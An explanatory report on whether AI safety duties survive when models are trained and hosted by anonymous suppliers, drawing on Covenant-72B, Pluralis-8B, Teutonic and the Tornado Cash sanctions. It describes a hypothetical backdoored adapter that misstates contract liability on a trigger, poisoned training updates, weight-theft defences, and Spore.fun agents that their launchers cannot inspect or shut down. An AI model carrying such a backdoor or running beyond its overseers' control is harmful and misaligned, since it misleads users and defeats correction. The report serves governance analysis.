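# Can safety requirements survive when AI training is assembled from anonymous suppliers?

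## How a model is assembled from anonymous suppliers

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer program adjusts during training until the model does its task well. Making and running a model requires training data, computing power, usually a further round of training to fit it to a purpose, and machines to host the finished product. The large AI companies own most of these components or buy them under contract from firms they know. Since about 2024, some start-ups and cryptocurrency projects have been building an alternative they call permissionless, in which anyone who follows the technical rules may supply a component without approval or an identity check. The buyer may know the supplier only by a pseudonym or a cryptocurrency address.

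Laws and proposals on AI safety mostly place duties on a developer, meaning an organisation that made the model, can test it and can withdraw it. How well those duties apply to a model made by anonymous suppliers depends on which components they supplied, which varies widely among working systems.

### Four purchases

Suppose a small company wants a language model to answer questions about shipping contracts and decides to buy every component on an open market.

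Assembling a model starts with text to train on. The buyer receives a set of files and, with luck, a licence and a record of where the text came from. DATA Network is one possible seller. Jones (2026), in *DATA Network Moves to Sui for AI Data Provenance*, reported that the project was retiring its own blockchain after a $30 million investment from the Sui Foundation and turning towards records of where training data comes from. Jones counted its licensing claims and commercial adoption among the unresolved questions, so DATA Network looks like a market still being built. A provenance record can tie a file to an account and a date without revealing who holds the account. Buyers can also use large public collections of web text for free, as both of the training runs described below did.

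The company then needs computation, and can either rent machines or pay for finished training work. Vast.ai is a marketplace for renting graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. The customer opens an account, sets up billing, uploads a login key and receives remote control of a machine. Pluralis, a start-up that organises training runs over the internet, gives these instructions to people who want to contribute to a run with a rented GPU. A contributor who follows them supplies hardware that belongs to somebody else, so the run's organiser is two steps away from the machine's owner.

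Bittensor, a blockchain network, is a market for the work itself. It is divided into submarkets, called subnets, each of which rewards participants in the network's own tokens for one kind of AI task. On a training subnet, the participant delivers changes to the model's weights, and the buyer sees an ID number registered on the blockchain. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ID can change owners, so a count of IDs gives only a minimum number of participants.

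The third purchase is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples that would turn a general model into a contract assistant. The seller delivers either a complete new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the buyer attaches to a base model. Covenant AI, the company behind the first run below, has listed a Bittensor subnet called Grail for this stage. It has also listed Templar for pre-training (the long first round of training, on general text) and Basilica for computation. The closest working example of strangers doing further training with their own choice of data and methods is Teutonic, a Bittensor competition held in the summer of 2026. Participants submitted whole improved models. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the description accompanying the resulting model, does not state how they were paid.

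Last, the company needs somewhere to run its model. Chutes, another Bittensor subnet, offers inference, which means running a trained model to answer queries. *Covenant Left. Bittensor Has Other 20+ State-of-the-Art Subnets*, from TAO Daily, a site that covers the Bittensor community, calls Chutes the largest subnet on the network. In the imagined purchase, the company hands over its weights, pays for use and gets a network address where its software can send questions. The company sees the answers, but unless the market offers some way to check, it can't tell which machine produced them or whether that machine ran the right weights.

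The company ends up with a working model and a list of accounts, addresses and ID numbers. It may still be able to name the firms that run some of the marketplaces, because anonymous suppliers often trade through an identifiable intermediary. The example is more extreme than the two largest documented cases, neither of which involved buying all four components from strangers.

### Dividing one training run among many computers

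Training repeats a single step a great many times. The program shows the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts each next word (the loss), and works out for every weight how much a small increase would raise or lower that loss. The resulting list of slopes is the gradient. The program then moves each weight a little way against its slope:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

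A model with billions of weights needs more memory and arithmetic than one processor can provide, so the organisers have to divide the work.

One way to divide the work is data parallelism, in which every participant holds a full copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the text. The participants then average their gradients and apply the same average, which keeps the copies identical. This averaging separates AI training from older volunteer computing such as SETI@home, which began sharing out radio-telescope recordings among home computers in 1999. Each SETI@home volunteer could process a batch and return the result without exchanging data with other volunteers. *GPT@home*, by the decentralised-training company Gensyn, calculates the communication needed for a model of one billion weights. At two bytes per weight, each participant must share 2 gigabytes after every step, which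 takes at least 16 seconds on a connection of one gigabit per second. For 72 billion weights, the same calculation gives about 19 minutes per step.

The other way is pipeline parallelism. A language model is a stack of layers, and each participant holds only a few of them. The first participant runs the text through its layers and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the next. This continues to the end of the stack, where the program measures the loss. Gradients then travel back along the same path. No participant needs to store the whole model, but neighbours constantly exchange data.

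The method used to divide up training determines who can be a supplier and how much of the model each supplier can see. In data parallelism, every supplier needs a large machine because it holds a complete copy of the model. In pipeline parallelism, each supplier holds only a slice of the model, so people with a single good graphics card can take part.

Big companies use the same techniques to connect their own data centres, and policy writing often fails to distinguish the two practices. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposed separate terms for them. Distributed training spreads the work over distant sites under one organisation, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Decentralised training uses computers contributed by many parties, and the paper's example is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that the start-up Prime Intellect trained in 2024. The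 paper's definition also requires that no central entity coordinate the work. INTELLECT-1 doesn't meet that requirement, since its organisers approved the participants in advance, and Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised. It is therefore more practical to distinguish the two by who owns the computers, and to establish the degree of central control separately for each run.

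### Covenant-72B

In March 2026 Covenant AI presented a language model with 72 billion weights, trained by unvetted participants on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Lidin and colleagues describe the training as the largest pre-training run of its kind, by both computation and model size. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought the model was comparable to a standard one from 2023 or 2024.

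The run used data parallelism between participants and moved in rounds. Each participant started from the same shared weights and trained alone for 30 steps, in a fixed window of 20 minutes. It then calculated how far its copy had moved:

update = shared weights at the start − own weights after 30 steps

Sending that update in full would have taken far too long, so the software compressed it. It cut the update into chunks of 4,096 numbers and kept only the 64 largest in each. Each kept number needs 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a compressed chunk takes 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 it would take at 32 bits per number. Each participant stored most of what it had left out and added it to the next round's update, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent. Communication took 70 seconds per round on average.

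Each participant uploaded its update to its own storage account with Cloudflare, a commercial internet company, rather than sending it to Covenant or writing it to the blockchain. The participant then told the network where the file was and how to access it. A validator running Covenant's Gauntlet software fetched the files, scored them mainly by whether they lowered the model's loss on small samples of text, and chose up to 20. Every participant then downloaded the chosen updates, averaged them, and subtracted the average from the shared weights before the next round.

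Anyone could register, though the organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre GPUs, which rules out most hobbyists. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates at each step, and about 17 had theirs accepted. At least 70 different IDs contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues tracked only the IDs, so they cannot tell how many people or companies were behind them.

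Covenant's own team did much of the remaining work. It selected the training text, starting with about 1.09 trillion tokens from DCLM, a public collection of web pages, followed by some 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material that mixed instructions, synthetic web text, code and mathematics with more ordinary web text. The team converted the text into tokens in advance and hosted the files. The system assigned each participant a portion, which let the validator test whether an update reflected the assigned text. The team also adjusted the training during the run. When fewer participants joined than planned, it kept the step size constant for a while so that training could go on longer, and when progress stalled late in the run, it reduced the weight given to each round's average update.

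The team did all the fine-tuning in-house, outside the open network, training the finished model on a further 14.8 billion tokens in two stages to produce a chat version. It then released both versions, along with intermediate copies, under an Apache licence, which lets anyone download, alter and redistribute them. The report names its nine authors, so a regulator with questions about Covenant-72B could easily have found the name of someone to ask, even though the owners of most of the hardware were unknown.

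### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis Research is also an identifiable business. Weiss (2025) reported that it had raised $7.6 million in a funding round led by the venture capital firms CoinFund and Union Square Ventures, and named Alexander Long as its founder and chief executive. The company's training system is called Agora. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's public test run, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, in which 330 contributor nodes, most of them single consumer graphics cards, helped to train a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens.

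Agora combines both kinds of parallelism. Pluralis divided the model's 32 blocks of layers into seven stages and placed several copies of each stage on different machines. Programs called trainers, which held none of the weights, read the text and sent each sample to a machine in the first stage. They collected the activations and passed them to a machine in the second stage, and so on to the seventh and back. Uncompressed, the activations for one sample come to about 671 megabits at each boundary between stages, which would take more than three seconds to send over the slowest home connection Pluralis accepted. Pluralis therefore restricted the activations to a narrow range of patterns that could be described with a hundredth of the data. To keep copies of the same stage from diverging, the system averaged 5 per cent of their weights every 20 steps, covering all the weights every 400 steps.

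Contributors could serve only the five middle stages, which held four blocks each. The first and last stages held the other 12 blocks and ran on Pluralis' own machines throughout training. Pluralis also ran the first 5,000 of the 60,000 training steps entirely on its own machines. After that, it kept 44 machines in the run, with 8 on the first stage, 16 on the last and 4 on each middle stage, alongside a maximum of about 60 contributors at a time. Only Pluralis machines averaged the weights, because an unreliable contributor could drop out partway through and leave some of the weights unaveraged for everyone.

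Applicants joined through a Pluralis service called the Authorizer. It could check a machine's memory, connection speed and accessibility, and whether the applicant was running an unmodified copy of the software. It then assigned the machine to a stage and issued a short-lived signed credential, so Pluralis could remove a participant by not renewing the credential. Demand far exceeded capacity, and 208 of the 612 internet addresses that applied got in at least once.

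Pluralis did little to check who contributors were. Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow* explains that a contributor's identity is an access token from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that the token is used at admission only for identification. A Hugging Face account is free and requires a working email address. Pluralis' *Running Agora* shows that giving Pluralis an email address is optional. The company thus had a dated record of which account ran which machine at which stage, but no legal names. "Permissionless" is a slightly generous description, because the admission service automatically screened equipment and software, but it did not vet people.

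Avraham and colleagues introduce Agora as a system in which no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster, but later write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", and that they hope to remove central orchestration in future. The second description fits the facts of the run better. They also say that no single party ever possesses the full weights. That is true of contributors, but Pluralis had machines at every stage and saved checkpoints, copies of the current weights, to cloud storage every 500 steps, so it could have assembled the whole model.

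### What the strangers supplied

Set side by side, the two runs divide the work as follows.

| Task | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the data | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| Supplying the computers | At least 70 participants, known by blockchain ID | 330 contributor nodes, known by Hugging Face account, plus Pluralis' own machines |
| Admitting participants | Open registration on Bittensor; up to 20 updates accepted per round | Pluralis' Authorizer, about 60 contributors at a time |
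| Scoring the work | A validator running Gauntlet | Automatic checks on software, connection and completed averaging rounds |
| Storing the updates | Each participant, in its own Cloudflare account | Gradients stayed on each machine; Pluralis nodes saved the checkpoints |
| Fine-tuning | Covenant AI, outside the network | Not part of the run, which was pre-training only |
| Publishing | Covenant AI: weights and report | Pluralis: code, live dashboard and report |

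In both cases, anonymous suppliers contributed mainly computation. This narrows the safety problem considerably, because a known team chose the training data and could stop the run by withdrawing its own services or software. But suppliers could still send back false or harmful updates, and every participant in Covenant-72B held a complete copy of the model during training.

### The two projects since

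Covenant AI fell out with Bittensor within weeks of presenting its model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported on 9 April that the company was leaving the network. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping effective control while claiming to have given it up. Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant's subnets, removed its moderation rights and sold tokens to pressure the company. Steeves replied that he could not suspend those payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Dare promised that Covenant's training work would continue elsewhere.

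The dispute bears on who could be held accountable for such a network. Dare's allegations remain contested, but according to TAO Daily, Steeves had rebuilt Covenant's old subnet from scratch as Teutonic four days after the departure. That is considerable practical influence for one known person to have over a network advertised as having no controlling party.

Teutonic also let strangers supply more than computers. Covenant had given participants the text and the training procedure, whereas Teutonic gave them the current best model and asked for a better one. Each participant decided which data to use, how long to train and on what hardware, within a fixed model design. An automatic evaluator compared each new model with the current best on identical passages of text, and replaced the old model only if the new one predicted them better by a set margin. From 2 June to 10 August 2026 the competition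 ran 2,163 such comparisons, and the best model was replaced 203 times. The winner, with 8.6 billion weights, therefore descends from a long chain of training sessions whose data nobody has listed. Dendrite Holdings does not identify even the 12 datasets used for the evaluations, and states that no safety training is documented. The organisers are named and controlled the test, but they did not control what went into the model. This makes Teutonic a harder case for a safety requirement than either of the larger projects, and a warning against assuming that strangers will always supply only computers.

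Pluralis has stayed closer to its original plan. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a further run in September 2026, Pluralis-13B, which covered 62.4 billion tokens as a test of new machinery. (The same page puts Pluralis-8B at 531.8 billion tokens, somewhat above the figure in the technical report.) In the new version, contributors' machines pass activations directly to one another instead of through central trainers, which removes one of the points at which Pluralis could watch or interrupt the work. The company has also experimented with post-training. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes sending a compressed copy of a whole 8.3-billion-weight model to every participating Mac every few minutes. Agora splits the model among contributors during pre-training, but that does not automatically extend to post-training.

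### Four requirements and three views

Here, a safety requirement is a duty meant to keep a model from causing serious harm. Four such requirements matter for models built this way. Responsibility means that an identifiable person or organisation answers for the model and what it does. Evaluation means that somebody with sufficient access tests the complete model for dangerous abilities and behaviour, before release and after important changes. Detection of tampering means that somebody checks the components and purchased work for sabotage, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off), and checks that suppliers did the work they sold. Recall means that somebody can withdraw a model or component from use once a fault is found, along with its copies and the models others have derived from it.

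People disagree about how many of these duties survive. Some think safety rules fail without an identifiable developer, because every duty needs someone who can be ordered to perform it and penalised for neglecting it. Others, including many who build these systems, think an open training protocol can enforce safety by itself, through rules that every participant's software has to follow. A third group thinks someone can still be held legally responsible, because even a network of anonymous suppliers depends on companies, founders and hosts with names and addresses.

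## The view that safety rules fail without an identifiable developer

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, make the fullest case for the first of these views. They argue that the European Union's AI Act, the US government's voluntary guidance on AI risk and the large AI companies' own safety policies all rest on the assumption that somebody can find a developer, deployer or operator and hold it to the rules. They call this way of governing normative address, which means communicating a rule to an agent that can understand it and change its behaviour. Preventive measures such as licences, tests before release and duties to build privacy into a product also begin with an instruction to a person, so a regulator with nobody to instruct loses them along with the fines.

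In *Local AI Governance*, Sokhansanj (2025) raises a similar worry about AI on personal computers. Existing policies assume that large companies run AI in data centres, but regulators cannot see an open model running on someone's own machine.

### Four conditions

Hu and Rong say such rules depend on four conditions. Identifiability means there is somebody to instruct or penalise over the system's behaviour. Detectability means others can observe whether that person complies. Jurisdictional authority means some government has legitimate power over the person. Responsiveness means the person can understand the rule, weigh the consequences and act on it, and that doing so changes what the system does.

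Suppose the adapter that the shipping company in the previous section bought for its contract assistant contains a backdoor, which makes the assistant misstate who pays for delays whenever a contract names a certain port. An investigator looking for the adapter's seller finds only a blockchain address. The investigator can identify the shipping company, which chose the components and deployed the assistant, but the company trained nothing and can't explain the fault. There would be no identifiable party at all only if the buyer were anonymous too.

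The fault is also hard to detect, because the company received only a file of numbers and never saw the training examples used to produce it. The company's host may run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's administrator cannot read. Hu and Rong treat this sealing as ruling out outside monitoring. That seems too strong, because the same hardware can issue a signed statement identifying the program it ran, though the statement doesn't show whether the program is safe.

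The seller, the host and the owners of the rented machines may all live in different countries, and a business can leave a country with strict rules, as Bitcoin miners did after China banned mining in 2021. Regulators face these problems with well-known companies too, but anonymity makes the problems worse because an investigator who doesn't know where a supplier lives can't tell which country's courts to go to.

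Hu and Rong regard the failure of responsiveness as the most fundamental. Even if the police found the seller, and the seller cooperated fully and deleted the adapter, the copies held by the shipping company and every other customer would still work. The shipping company can detach the adapter in minutes, so an order to the buyer would succeed for this one assistant. The conditions fail mainly for the components and for any other products that contain them.

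### Two ways to fail

Hu and Rong sort these breakdowns into two kinds. In an accountability gap, a regulator cannot find anyone to answer for the system. In an incapacitation gap, the regulator finds the right person, but that person can no longer change or stop it. Either gap is enough to make a safety rule fail, they argue, because an order has to reach someone and have an effect. They illustrate this with the Algorithmic Corporation, a legal entity proposed by Arbel and colleagues that people would own and AI systems would operate. It would give courts someone to hold liable, but fining the owners would not halt an agent whose weights anyone can download and that runs on strangers' computers.

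This reasoning holds for orders to a particular person, but a regulator who cannot name a program's author may still be able to order a known hosting company to stop running it. To rule that out, Hu and Rong need a further argument about the cumulative effect of decentralisation.

They divide an AI system into six layers: the weights, the training, the computers, the harness (the instructions, tools and limits that turn a model into an agent), the agent's identity, and its ownership. Control can fail even if no layer is fully decentralised. If a regulator orders the contract assistant's host to stop running it, an operator who has kept a copy of the weights can rent machines elsewhere. If every commercial host refuses, a compressed version may run on a desktop computer. An order to remove the adapter from a model-sharing site comes too late if other people have already copied it, and freezing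 a bank account achieves little if the operator pays in cryptocurrency. A determined regulator could probably deal with any one of these escapes, but together they give the operator a way round each order.

The argument depends on each layer being replaceable, so it fails wherever a layer has no substitute. Pluralis-8B could not have continued without its first and last stages, which ran only on the company's own machines. Hu and Rong place Covenant-72B at the most decentralised end of the training layer, yet Covenant AI controlled the data and the rules of the run. Kryś and colleagues think a true peer-to-peer network might leave no obvious point of accountability, but they point out that running open weights at scale still takes specialised computers, which are typically in large clusters.

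The best evidence that the layers can combine is Spore.fun, an experiment that Hu and Rong studied in 2025. It runs AI agents inside sealed hardware on an open computing market. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token, pays for its own computing and creates a modified offspring when the token's market value passes a threshold. Hu and Rong count five generations, and report that the people who launched the agents cannot inspect them, seize their money or shut them down. However, the agents are built on existing open models, and neither of the two large training runs came close to being that far beyond its operators' control. Hu and Rong propose building the limits into the protocols themselves, which is close to the second view.

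### The problem of many hands

Blame was hard to assign long before AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of settling how much each person answers for when many contribute to a decision. Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computer systems make this worse, because their workings are opaque and people come to treat bugs as a routine excuse. In 2023 Cobbe, Veale and Singh wrote about accountability in algorithmic supply chains, where different organisations provide different parts of a system. Hu and Rong read this older work as assuming that the responsible people or organisations exist, and that the difficulty lies in working out which of them is responsible for what.

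If named firms had supplied the contract assistant's base model, adapter and hosting, a customer who lost money could sue all three and let the judge divide the blame. With an anonymous adapter seller, the judge might divide the blame the same way, but the customer could not collect the seller's share.

Hu and Rong go further and claim that the category of responsible agent is absent in decentralised AI. That may be true of agents like those of Spore.fun, though even there somebody launched the first generation. It isn't true of the sellers of data, adapters and computation, who are people or companies using pseudonyms. Investigators can sometimes trace a pseudonym, for instance when its owner exchanges tokens for ordinary money at a firm that checks identities. For most suppliers in this report's examples, the missing name is a practical obstacle whose size varies from case to case.

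### Tornado Cash

Hu and Rong's main example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a set of programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone can follow payments on Ethereum from one address to another, but Tornado Cash hides the link between the address that pays in and the one that is paid. A user pays a fixed sum, such as 1 ETH (Ethereum's own currency), into a pool of identical deposits and keeps a secret code. Later the user proves they know a valid code without revealing which deposit it belongs to, and the program pays the sum to a new address. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to alter the programs, so nobody could change or stop them without changing Ethereum itself.

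The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, alleging that its users had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of its developers, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for facilitating $1.2 billion of money laundering, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction*. Tornado Cash's programs kept processing transactions. Hu and Rong conclude that even imprisonment had no effect on the running code.

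The code survived, but most of its users left. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared weekly activity on Ethereum before and after the sanctions, up to the end of 2023. Average deposits fell from about 1,184 a week to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, examined three blockchains and found that activity on each dropped by more than 90 per cent within a month, with no substantive recovery by June 2025. (They put the earlier average on Ethereum at 3,800 deposits a week, which is impossible to square with their own total of about 202,000 over more than five years. The New York figures are a safer guide to the scale.)

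Intermediaries account for much of the fall. The main websites for using the mixer went offline, and some exchanges blocked payments involving its addresses. Major wallet programs disabled access or displayed warnings, and some of the companies that pass transactions to the blockchain refused to handle the mixer's transactions. The decline then reinforced itself because, as Cristodaro and colleagues explain, each deposit is hidden among the others, so everyone who leaves makes the service worse for those who stay.

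Brownworth and colleagues also looked at builders, the specialists who assemble transactions into blocks for Ethereum. Twelve of them built about 79 per cent of all blocks. Builders as a group kept including Tornado Cash transactions after the sanctions, but some large ones stopped when a US court upheld the Treasury's position in August 2023. Two builders then produced over half of the blocks that contained such transactions, so a network meant to have no gatekeepers had come to depend on very few firms for this traffic. Those blocks paid lower fees than others, so money doesn't explain why some builders kept including the transactions.

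Hu and Rong cite both studies and accept that compliance by intermediaries cut the mixer's use, but they treat the code's survival as decisive and count deterrence as a failure because of it. This is a mistake because deterrence works on people, and the sanctions changed the behaviour of users, exchanges and block builders who had no part in writing the code.

The effect partly faded. By the end of 2023, every pool except the largest held more than its pre-sanctions average. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) recounts that the Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, after an appeals court ruled that it could not block such code as property. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, has since found more money in the mixer than ever before, from about a third fewer depositors. This conflicts with the findings of Cristodaro and colleagues, probably because Bitquery's records run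 into 2026, while theirs stop three months after the sanctions ended. On 23 July 2026, the mixer received 968 deposits, the most in a day that year up to that point. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026) attributed this largely to one thief, who moved $44 million through the mixer in under two hours.

The criminal cases remain unsettled. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) reports that a US jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on two other charges. Pertsev has appealed. L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal* (2025) reports that prosecutors must prove that Pertsev could control, stop or modify the service, and that they rely on the website, which the developers could still change. The defence objects that the evidence of website use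 comes from 123 records collected over one week. The case therefore depends on Hu and Rong's condition of responsiveness, and on whether the developers kept control of any important part of the service.

Scaring users away weakens a mixer, which needs many of them, but not a downloaded model, which works just as well for a single user. However, a large model needs expensive processors that somebody must supply for as long as it runs, while Ethereum runs the mixer's programs for a small fee. Pressure on intermediaries would probably disrupt a training run in progress far more than the use of weights that people have already downloaded.

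### Who takes part

If rules bind only the people a regulator can find, hiding may become easier than complying. *Permissionless Scaling*, a blog post about Covenant-72B drafted with the help of an AI model, concludes that this kind of training really benefits people who want capable AI without having to do safety work, comply with the law or protect a reputation. It adds that anonymous participants face no penalty for submitting harmful updates. If this is right, stricter rules for known developers would gradually push the people the rules most need to reach onto open networks.

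The post has no data on participants, and the blockchain IDs and account names from the two large runs don't show why anyone joined. More is known about the organisers. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the most prominent start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in venture capital, and described their aims as wider access to AI, open innovation and a counterweight to the largest companies. These stated aims are weak evidence of motive, but the companies have named founders and investors and have made little effort to hide.

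Bittensor's token payments give contributors a clear reason to take part, but avoiding safety costs currently seems like a poor one. Joining Covenant-72B took expensive hardware, and anyone could download the result for free. Someone who wants a model without safeguards can retrain a better open-weight model on much less hardware. Kryś and colleagues raise the possibility that the companies now releasing good open weights might stop, which could change this.

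Coin mixers offer a rough test of the argument because sanctions made one open system, Tornado Cash, risky for law-abiding people to use. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Crypto privacy after sanctions* found that demand for mixing outlasted the sanctions. NewsBTC's *Crypto Mixing Is Back And Criminals Adapted Faster Than The Rules Did*, which summarises the Cambridge research, reports that the sanctions drove out ordinary users more effectively than criminals, as the incentive argument would predict. The same research counts against the idea that users move to whichever service has the weakest rules. Tornado Cash handled about a quarter of mixing in 2025, while 71 per cent went through Railgun, a rival that screens deposits against lists of suspect addresses.

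## The view that open training protocols can enforce safety

Some builders of open training networks argue that the lack of a controlling developer is a safety advantage, because a company that owns a model can alter it in private, whereas a protocol is public and binds everyone alike. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument. Long runs Pluralis, which builds the kind of system the paper defends.

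### Long's case for lower risk

Long expects companies to stop giving away the weights of their best models, because they have to recover training costs that can reach hundreds of millions of dollars. A handful of firms and governments would then control the most capable AI. In Long's alternative, Protocol Learning, people pool their computers to train a model and receive shares in it according to how much computation they supplied. The finished model stays divided among their machines, and customers pay to use it.

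Long argues that Protocol Learning would expose tampering because the design, the mixture of training data and every later change would be public. Users of a closed model can judge whether it is generally useful, but they can't see how the company trained it, so they may adopt a model that somebody has poisoned to misbehave in rare situations. Long concludes that making training public removes this whole category of risk.

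That conclusion is too strong, because a public recipe shows only what participants should have done. An update is a file of numbers with no record of the text that produced it, so Covenant's validator had to test updates against the assigned text. Teutonic had no common recipe to publish. Long's own review of earlier research warns that participants may change a model's behaviour by sending incorrect gradients. Publishing the data does let outsiders search it for planted material, which closed developers rarely allow, but for Covenant that would have meant searching more than a trillion tokens.

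Long thinks shared ownership would also weaken the race between AI companies, which tempts each to cut corners on safety for fear that a rival will get ahead. If a pooled network could gather more computing power than any single company, rivals would gain more by joining it than by competing with it. Smaller countries, which today can only buy models made elsewhere, could contribute computers and have a say in a model's design. Long gives the example of AI tutors. If most schools used tutors built on a few companies' models, those companies would shape how a generation of students answers questions such as whether oligopolies are bad.

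This argument needs the network to outgrow the largest companies, and neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B came close to that size. Networks could also race one another, as Bittensor's subnets already do for shares of the same payments. Because shares are allocated by the computation contributed, the owner of the largest data centres could join and become the largest shareholder. Long accepts that bigger contributors would have more influence, but expects power to be less concentrated than it is now. Contributors would earn most by training the most useful model at the lowest cost, which Long considers a strength of the design. However, this incentive gives them no reason to pay for safety testing unless the protocol rewards it.

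Long's case also rests on how hard it would be to change a finished model. With open weights, one person can train away a model's safeguards and publish the result. In Protocol Learning, many participants would have to agree first, and Long expects them to hold changes to common standards of safety and responsible use. The paper doesn't specify a voting procedure. Requiring wide agreement would slow repairs as well as sabotage, since participants who discovered a backdoor would need the same consent to remove it. Long admits that a model held this way might be impossible to switch off, and calls that the most significant long-term risk of the approach.

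The protection disappears if anyone obtains a complete copy of the model, as every participant in Covenant-72B did. Pipeline parallelism alone doesn't prevent this, because a patient participant could copy one stage, leave, rejoin under another name and repeat until they had every stage.

### Weights that nobody can collect

Pluralis' answer is to keep altering the stages so that copies taken at different times don't fit together. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. In a model with only two weights, for example, the first stage might multiply its input by 6 and the second multiply the result by 5, so the model multiplies by 30. The software picks a random number, say 2, then multiplies the first weight by it and divides the second by it. The weights become 12 and 2.5, and the model still multiplies by 30. Next the software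 picks 4, which makes the weights 48 and 0.625. A thief who copied the first stage after the first change and the second stage after the second change has 12 and 0.625. Together they multiply by 7.5 instead of 30, so the stolen model is useless.

In a real model the weights form matrices, or tables of numbers. If V is the last matrix of one stage and U is the first matrix of the next, the software generates a random matrix T and makes two replacements:

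V becomes V × T, and U becomes T⁻¹ × U

T⁻¹ is the inverse of T, so the two cancel when data passes through both stages. The machine holding the first stage generates T and sends it to its neighbour. Both machines fold it into their weights and delete it, then later repeat the process with a new T. To join an old copy of one stage to a newer copy of the next, a thief needs the product of all the random matrices used in between. For a language model with one billion weights, each matrix contains 2,048 by 2,048 numbers, too many to guess.

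A participant that takes part in a change learns the most recent T and could use it to connect copies taken one step apart. The protocol therefore makes every newcomer wait two steps before joining, which is one minute with a change every 30 seconds.

Modern language models get extra protection from their design. Each layer adds its input to its output, which ties the weights in every stage to the random matrices on both sides of it. A thief must therefore copy all the stages within three consecutive steps. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of success as

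chance ≈ (n − 2) × (3pR)^S

where n is the number of steps, p is the thief's share of all the machines, R is the number of copies of each stage and S is the number of stages. They consider the model safe if 3pR stays below about 0.2. With ten copies of each stage, that limits the thief to roughly 0.7 per cent of the machines, a much stricter condition than an honest majority.

The number of stages matters just as much. At the 0.2 limit, a thief has about a one in 90 million chance of stealing a 20-stage model within a year, according to the formula. With seven stages, the number in Pluralis-8B, the same thief would probably succeed within a month or two. Long and colleagues have in mind models with 10 to 100 stages. They also propose keeping each machine at one stage and admitting the longest-waiting newcomers first. Both measures would make theft harder than the formula suggests.

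Their experiments used small models. They applied 10,000 successive changes to Qwen 2.5 with half a billion weights and Llama 3.2 with one billion, and found almost no effect on the models' predictions. At lower numerical precision, this required keeping a more precise copy of the weights on disk. The changes slowed the billion-weight model by about 3 per cent and used about 10 per cent more graphics memory. To check that training still worked, they trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, on 1.9 billion tokens each. The final losses were within 0.01 of those from ordinary training.

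They also simulated the theft by assembling a Llama model from mismatched layers and measuring its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each point. It exceeded 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. They then tried to repair the stolen model by training it further. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 per cent of the training needed to build an equally good model from scratch. Reaching the harder target of 17 took about 80 per cent, so the stolen layers saved less of the training. Nobody has shown that these proportions hold for much larger models.

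The method could block malicious fine-tuning of the whole model because ordinary fine-tuning needs every layer, so someone with only a few can't do it alone. They would first have to pay for most of a new training run, which an individual or small group couldn't afford for a large model. A wealthy organisation could still train its own version, particularly since the recipe would be public. Anyone could also fine-tune a different model with open weights, or collect the protected model's answers and train an imitation on them.

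Long and colleagues' guarantee depends on secure connections, a mostly honest network and a separate way of checking that participants do their work correctly. Neighbouring machines must also delete each random matrix after using it. All the experiments ran on a single machine, so they don't show how the method copes with a real network or with thieves who exploit clues such as timing. Pluralis' own systems haven't kept the full weights from everybody. The company could have assembled Pluralis-8B itself, and its post-training experiment gave contributors the whole model.

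Long's two safety claims are also in tension. Protocol Learning would publish the training recipe but hide the finished weights, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that hiding them prevents some safety evaluations. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour together and publish the results. They would hide the weights mainly so that participants can charge for access, which they couldn't do if anyone could copy the model.

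### Rules built into the protocol

Hu and Rong, by contrast, turn to protocols because they have concluded that orders to developers will fail. They want rules that work even if nobody reads them, and compare these to the barrier down the middle of a road, which stops a car whether or not the driver knows the law. They borrow the philosopher John Searle's distinction between rules that tell people how to behave and rules that define an activity, as the rules of chess define a legal move. On a network built this way, the software would not count a forbidden update as a contribution, so nobody would have to find and punish the sender.

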